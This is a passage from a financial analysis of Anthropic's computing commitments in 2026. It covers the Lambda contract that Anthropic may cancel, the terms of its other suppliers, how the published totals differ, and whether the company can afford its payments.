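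Hut 8 has little at stake, since its tenant would still owe the rent. But a public cancellation might lead investors to ask more questions when Hut 8 borrows for the second phase, although they would mainly be relying on the tenant's credit, as they did with the first bond.

### Why Anthropic might keep the right without using it

Lambda has nothing to deliver before the second half of 2027, so Anthropic has little or nothing to pay before then, unless it agreed to pay in advance. Cancelling now would save almost no money in the coming year, and Anthropic would lose a possible source of computing that might be hard to replace.

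The right to cancel is also valuable because Anthropic does not know how much compute it will need. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. Anthropic could lose customers to competitors if it arranges too little, or be unable to pay if it arranges too much. EconoTimes reports that he described planning around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning Anthropic expects to do better about nine times in ten. If growth is that low, a right to cancel could spare Anthropic from paying for capacity it doesn't need, and if growth is higher, Anthropic can keep the contract.

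Suppose Anthropic has agreed to pay $100 for a certain amount of computing, and the market price a year from now will be either $80 or $130. If it cancels today, it will pay the market price in both cases. If it gives up its right to cancel, it will pay $100 in both, which saves $30 if the price rises and wastes $20 if it falls. If it keeps the right, it can pay $100 if the price rises, or cancel and pay $80 if it falls. Keeping the right never costs more than the other two choices, as long as Lambda can deliver.

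That last assumption is weak because Lambda will struggle to borrow while Anthropic keeps the right to leave, and without loans it cannot buy the chips. If Anthropic waits too long, Lambda may no longer be able to provide the computing. Anthropic therefore has a reason to settle the matter well before the halls open, even though it has little to pay in the meantime.

Anthropic's right to cancel may not last indefinitely. Some contracts require the buyer to cancel within a set period after a missed deadline, and others end the right once the supplier fixes the problem. Neither company has said whether Anthropic could still cancel if Lambda signed a lease now.

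Anthropic's statement about its intentions is weak evidence of what it will do. It is carefully limited to "at present", so Anthropic could change its mind without breaking a promise. Anthropic also made the statement nine days before its shares began trading, when a public break with a supplier would have been unwelcome. But it was legally liable for misleading statements in the prospectus, so it had probably not decided to cancel by then.

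### The $213.8 billion of conditional and terminable commitments

Lambda's contract is one of several that Anthropic cannot count on. On 2 November, Anthropic said that arrangements totalling about $213.8 billion were subject to "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". The conditions included suppliers obtaining financing, buildings or regulatory approval. Lambda's $34.9 billion was about 16% of the total. Nscale's contract, which depends on financing that Nscale must use its "best efforts" to find, made up another 21%.

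The conditional contracts made up about 24% of everything Anthropic had committed to spend as of November. In September, Reuters had reported, in a story carried by KSL, that Anthropic's $518 billion plan with six partners relied largely on contracts the company could not cancel. Both can be accurate, because about three-quarters of the larger November total was not conditional.

Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due by the end of September 2027. These contracts therefore matter mostly for Anthropic's growth in 2028 and beyond. If several of them failed, Anthropic would not run short of computing immediately, but it would have to replace the capacity while other AI developers were trying to do the same.

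The $213.8 billion total for contracts that could end early also seems to leave out the SpaceX agreements. If both agreements ended as early as their notice periods allow, Anthropic would avoid well over $4.3 billion of payments by the end of September 2027. Anthropic may have left them out because neither side could yet give notice.

Anthropic also warned in the same filing about suppliers that rely on outside financing or credit support to buy chips and build capacity, a description that closely fits Lambda. If that support became unavailable or more expensive, Anthropic wrote, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

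Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic, gave a much harsher forecast on 25 October, writing that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among neoclouds. Musk has an interest in this view, since SpaceX competes with neoclouds for customers like Anthropic. In August, lenders offered about twice the amount Lambda wanted to borrow for a contract with Nvidia, and later that month Lambda raised about $1 billion for chips that Microsoft will lease, as Stanciuc reported. But each loan was for only about $1 billion, so neither is good evidence that Lambda could borrow more than $10 billion against a contract that Anthropic can cancel.

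### The latest information

The most recent disclosure about the contract's status is Anthropic's filing of 10 November. Patience's article of 19 November repeated the missed deadline and the right to cancel without reporting any change. Anthropic had good reason to disclose any cancellation before selling shares to the public, so the contract was probably still in place when trading began that day.

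The silence since then is harder to interpret. Public companies in the United States generally have four business days to report the end of a major contract, but many contracts made in the ordinary course of business are exempt. Anthropic might argue that the exemption covers a contract with one of its many computing suppliers. Its next full account of its commitments should come in its annual report in early 2027. Nvidia might reveal something sooner, because its quarterly reports include the leases it expects to pass on to other companies.

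## How the deal fits Anthropic's other computing contracts

If the Texas contract fell through, Anthropic would still have computing agreements with at least ten other suppliers. Lambda's $34.9 billion is about 4% of everything Anthropic has committed to spend, but that share understates the contract's relative size because some of the other commitments run for up to 20 years. Lambda would receive about $5.8 billion a year, while Microsoft's minimum is about $6.7 billion a year by Sean's calculation.

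### The main contracts

Most of the values and dates below come from Anthropic's S-1 and its amendments. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) collect the terms in the October filing, and Sean and Cape Fear Advisors covered the changes of 2 November. The capacity figures come mainly from press reports and, for Amazon and Broadcom, from the investment firm InterCapital.

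| Supplier | Value | Start and term | Capacity | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | – | Minimum owed regardless of use |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Up to 5 GW | Minimum owed regardless of use |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | – | Minimum owed, but Anthropic can cancel undelivered blocks |
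| Broadcom-related chip leases | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, chips arriving from 2027 | About 3.5 GW | Signed leases |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | More than 300 MW at the first site | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion program | Announced November 2025 | – | Program total, not a known minimum |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | Six years, site due in 2027 | About 460 MW | Depends on financing |
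| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Six years, probably from late 2027 at the earliest | About 350 MW | Anthropic may cancel |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | – | Committed, other terms unclear |
| AMD | – | – | Probably about 2 GW | Depends on price, financing and other terms |
| CoreWeave | – | Multi-year | – | Unclear |

The contracts' values cannot be meaningfully added because the cloud companies' figures are minimums, SpaceX's is a maximum, and Fluidstack's is the announced size of a building program. Anthropic also agreed in early November to buy about $10 billion more from Microsoft and Google.

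AMD's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover 8 gigawatts, and OpenAI announced 6 of those in 2025, so Anthropic's share is inferred to be 2 gigawatts. Two of the suppliers, Akamai and CoreWeave, do not appear in Anthropic's prospectus. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with the suppliers' own filings and found Akamai's contract only in Akamai's filings. CoreWeave has mentioned Anthropic in press releases and an investor presentation, but not in its securities filings.

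Anthropic may also have promised Nscale or Lambda about $6 billion more than the table shows. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the draft S-1, put the two companies' combined contracts at up to $86 billion. The amounts that depend on Nscale's financing and Lambda's lease total $79.5 billion. The difference could be a Lambda order that does not need the Texas site, since Cape Fear Advisors described the $34.9 billion as part of the Lambda commitment. Anthropic could also have reduced one of the contracts between the draft and the November amendment.

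### Hut 8's other campus

Anthropic also depends on Hut 8's River Bend campus in Louisiana, which Fluidstack leases with Google supporting Fluidstack's credit. The base term of that lease appears to be worth about $7.0 billion, the difference between Hut 8's $26.6 billion total for River Bend and Beacon Point and the $19.6 billion for Beacon Point alone.

The chips at River Bend are probably TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom helps to make. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, for a new company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The chips would reportedly go to four states, including Louisiana. Broadcom would support the chips' resale value, which would protect the senior lenders if Anthropic stops paying.

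According to the research group Epoch AI, Google and Broadcom take on such risks because both sell more when more customers use TPUs. Lenders know the two companies better than they know Anthropic or Fluidstack, so borrowing becomes cheaper if Google and Broadcom agree to absorb part of any loss. They also don't have to supply the money themselves.

Nvidia has much the same motive in Texas, but it takes more risk. Google would have to pay at River Bend only if Fluidstack defaulted, whereas Nvidia is the tenant and owes rent as soon as Hut 8 hands over a hall. River Bend should open first, so Anthropic may be using a Hut 8 building in Louisiana before it has anything in Texas.

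### Nscale and SpaceX

Nscale's contract is the closest match to Lambda's. It lasts six years, uses Nvidia chips at a single new site, costs almost the same per megawatt, and relies on a young company that has to borrow heavily. Nscale's site is in West Virginia and should open in 2027, according to w.media.

Lambda mainly needs to lease a building, though it also needs loans, while Nscale still needs financing. Nscale has promised its "best efforts" to raise the money, which means that it must make a serious attempt but would probably not be in breach if lenders turned it down. Its contract is also larger relative to its business. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the contract's yearly value is about 23 times Nscale's revenue, and the same comparison for Lambda, the more established business, gives about four.

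The two contracts could easily fail together, because each supplier probably has to borrow more than $10 billion to buy chips from the same company at about the same time. A lender that lost confidence in neoclouds would refuse both suppliers, and Anthropic would then have to replace about 810 megawatts of capacity.

SpaceX, by contrast, already has machines running. Its first contract with Anthropic was worth about $45 billion through May 2029, but Elon Musk soon played down its length, writing that "SpaceX has not committed to leasing Colossus for years", referring to its data center. He described a 180-day lease, after which either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. He said the term was short because SpaceX might need the compute back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. An amended SpaceX prospectus gave the initial period as three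 months.

By October, Anthropic had agreed to expand the arrangement and spend up to $120.5 billion, and it expected to have all the capacity in December, Zinner reported. The initial periods now end in January and March 2027, so the companies evidently extended the protected time as they added capacity.

The $120.5 billion is far more than Anthropic has to pay. If the agreements ended as early as the notice periods allow, Anthropic would have paid SpaceX under $30 billion, about a quarter of the maximum. SpaceX has good reason to keep Anthropic as a customer, because the contract's yearly value equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue by Cape Fear Advisors' measure. But SpaceX also develops its own AI models, and if it wanted the chips for them, Anthropic would have only 90 days to move.

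Anthropic therefore relies on SpaceX for compute it needs now and on Nscale and Lambda for compute it expects to need in 2028. None of the three is as dependable as the big cloud companies, which have the money to build what they have sold. Even they can have delays. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late, Sean noted.

### Why the published totals differ

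Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments rose from $135 billion to $900.9 billion in about ten weeks. Most of the increase came from counting more kinds of commitment, though Anthropic also signed more contracts in that time.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $135 billion | AFP, September | Apparently a selection of recent deals |
| $517 billion | The Information, September | Computing deals made in 11 months |
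| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September | Six partners over about ten years, from the confidential draft S-1 |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn, October | Cloud computing purchases only |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, October | $417 billion of computing deals, plus an estimate for TPU capacity from 2028 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, October | Cloud purchases and chip leases, apparently with the TPU estimate |
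| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, with later contracts |

AFP's $135 billion total cannot include every contract, because Amazon's alone is worth $110 billion, and adding Nscale's and Lambda's brings the sum to about $190 billion. AFP may have added one of the $10 billion deals reported that summer to the Lambda, Nscale and first SpaceX contracts, which come to $125 billion.

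The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives almost the same figure as Reuters, so both figures may come from the same draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) says the draft's total covered roughly a decade, while the November total covers almost two decades.

The October figures come from a prospectus in which Anthropic left the overall total blank, so reporters added up different parts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave a narrow total and a broad one. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) included $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic excludes from its table of commitments because the amount depends on prices and delivery. Forlini also dated the other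 $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which is probably a misreading, because Anthropic's purchase commitments on that day were only $54.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

The November totals are the most complete because they include leases on buildings, chips and power. Contracts with disclosed values account for about $649 billion of the $895.4 billion, if Anthropic counts its SpaceX contract in full. The other $246 billion or so presumably covers AMD, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and many data center and power contracts. Some of the power contracts last 20 years, which helps explain why about half of the $900.9 billion falls due after 2030. The Broadcom chip leases last only five years.

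A single total is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic must pay soon. It combines a minimum payment to Google next year with rent on a power plant in 2044, and it includes contracts that may never take effect, such as Lambda's.

### The demand behind the contracts

Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Much of the growth came from Claude Code, which writes and edits software, and Cowork, which does similar work on office tasks. Both use far more compute than a chatbot because they may work on one task for a long time. The Information reported that demand for the two products surprised Anthropic.

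Converge Digest, a trade publication, wrote that limited capacity periodically affected Claude's availability at busy times, and Anthropic restricted how much each customer could use Claude Code. In *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, Ojha cites those limits as evidence that the computing deals serve real customers, since a company with too few users would have no reason to limit usage. Ojha also writes that usage grew 80-fold in the year to the first quarter of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with revenue, which grew about 14-fold in the first half, so the figure may be an annualised rate based on a few months of very fast growth.

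In its S-1, Anthropic wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and had underestimated its needs. This helps justify its spending to investors, but the price it paid for extra capacity supports the claim.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute. SpaceX probably supplied most of that short-term compute. It earned $5.03 billion that quarter from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

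The extra capacity reduced Anthropic's profits, though the company has not disclosed how much more it cost than long-term compute. If long-term compute cost a third less, buying it instead would have saved Anthropic about $1.7 billion, enough to turn its $567 million operating loss into a profit.

But turning customers away would also have been expensive, because a company whose Claude Code sessions keep hitting a limit can switch to a competitor and may not come back. Paying the premium was reasonable if Anthropic expected to replace the capacity soon.

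### Replacing short-term compute

Anthropic plans to "backfill" the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Much of that capacity would come from its Anthropic Direct program, in which it secures a building first and chooses the chips to lease later, when it knows more about demand and which chips are best. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first Anthropic Direct site opened in 2026. Fluidstack is one of the companies that develop and run these sites.

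A long contract can be cheaper because the supplier takes less risk. A supplier whose customer might leave after six months has to recover more of the chips' cost in that time, while a six-year commitment lets it spread the cost and borrow at a lower rate. The Lambda contract should work this way, provided that Anthropic gives up its right to cancel.

The drawback is that Lambda's site will take at least as long to become available as the 12 to 18 months that EconoTimes reports is typical for Anthropic's compute deals. Either side can give notice on the first SpaceX agreement in January 2027, before River Bend's first hall, Nscale's site and the first of the Broadcom-supplied TPUs become available later that year. Microsoft's contract, which began in November 2026, could fill some of the gap. Anthropic will probably keep paying SpaceX's higher prices for much of 2027, provided SpaceX continues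 the agreement.

### Competition for sites and chips

Anthropic buys compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all develop AI models and want the same compute for themselves. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders. Those three also have reasons to treat Anthropic well, since they own shares in it and earn fees when their cloud customers use Claude.

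Neoclouds such as Lambda and Nscale do not sell models that compete with Claude, so they have less reason to take capacity back from Anthropic. But they depend on Nvidia for chips, and until recently they were too small for an order of this size. The market research firm IDC (2026) noted in May that Anthropic had chosen SpaceX over CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius for a larger and more concentrated block of Nvidia chips. IDC took this as a sign that the market could not fully meet the largest developers' needs.

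By August, Lambda was able to offer Anthropic 350 megawatts at a single site in Texas, reportedly because Nvidia had leased the building. Other developers want similar sites. OpenAI has guarantees from Nvidia for its data center in Ohio and has ordered chips from AMD. If Anthropic cancelled its Texas contract, a rival could take the space.

Anthropic reduces its dependence on any one supplier by running Claude on four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its software can move work between them, according to Forlini. A shortage of Nvidia chips would therefore hurt Anthropic less than a developer that uses only Nvidia, though a shortage of data centers with power would affect all four families.

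### Can Anthropic pay?

Ehsan's accusation that Anthropic committed money it had not yet raised applies more to Anthropic's computing contracts as a whole than to the Lambda contract alone. At the end of September, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments equalled about 15% of its total commitments. But companies normally pay long-term rent out of future income, so the payment schedule is a better guide than the total to whether Anthropic can meet its commitments.

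| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments due in the year from 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 September | $131.9 billion |
| Unused bank credit | $14.8 billion |
| Anthropic's proceeds from the public share sale | $91.6 billion |
| Private sale of shares to seven companies | $26.0 billion |

The share sale figures come from Anthropic (2026) and are before fees. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, including $1.9 billion for existing shareholders. The record $81.3 billion in early reports did not include the extra shares the banks later bought.

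With the November money, Anthropic had about $249.5 billion, three and a half times the payments due in the year. Even without the share sale or any revenue, it could have made those payments with about $61 billion left for salaries and other costs.

Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is small by comparison. It includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations, Rijo reported. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

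Anthropic's computing commitments are harder to cover after the first year. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of them before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves about $381 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, and its costs other than compute are about $23 billion, excluding the donation charges.

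If revenue and those other costs stayed the same, Anthropic would have about $45 billion a year for compute. It would use up its $249.5 billion around the end of 2030, with another $449 billion of commitments still to pay. To cover the payments from revenue, it would need annual revenue of roughly $140 billion, about twice the third-quarter pace. If revenue fell by 25%, the money would run out in early 2030. These rough estimates leave out interest, taxes and new funding, and assume that every conditional contract goes ahead.

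Anthropic's revenue has been growing much faster than it would need to grow to cover the company's computing contracts. Cape Fear Advisors projected revenue of $81.7 billion over the next four quarters if growth keeps slowing, and $193.6 billion if revenue keeps rising 47% every quarter. It is implausible that 47% growth would last long, but even the lower projection is a fifth above the third-quarter pace. The annual computing bill also grows quickly, and payments to Lambda would start just as it jumps.

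The payments could also be higher than the schedule shows. Cape Fear Advisors attributed about $45.8 billion of the first year's payments to longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. That leaves roughly $20 billion, about what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if both agreements ended as early as possible. If the schedule is based on those early end dates, keeping SpaceX until September 2027 would add about $15 billion.

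### Suppliers that lend to their customer

Part of Anthropic's money comes from the companies it pays. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought the $26.0 billion of shares in the private sale. That sum equals 37% of the payments due in the year, but only about a tenth of the cash Anthropic then had.

Suppliers have also offered loans and other financing. Broadcom will lend up to $42 billion towards the rent on Anthropic's chips. It charges 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This lowers Anthropic's payments in the early years but raises them later, since $10 billion left unpaid for five years at that rate would grow to about $15.4 billion.

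Google offered up to $20 billion and Amazon up to $15 billion, both with conditions. Google can delay some of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so this financing would be least reliable in a downturn. Zinner reported that Google's offer also shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Google bought shares in November, so less than $20 billion may remain.

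### Customers who can leave

The greatest risk to Anthropic's ability to pay is that its customers have committed to very little future spending. Kahn reported that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future business, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic's own commitments last for years, and it cannot cancel most of them.

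Even if Anthropic kept all its customers, it might have to cut its prices to match competitors. It would then earn less from each dollar of compute while its bills stayed the same. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers that broke its usage policy. Anthropic would lose such revenue if it enforced the policy strictly.

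Rijo reported that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in the previous 12 months. This is strong evidence of current demand, but customers whose spending grew this fast can also reduce it quickly.

Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. Even if it increased those contracts tenfold, they would cover less than a quarter of what it expects to owe by the end of 2030. In a slump, it could save money fastest by giving SpaceX notice and cancelling contracts like Lambda's, but it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums.
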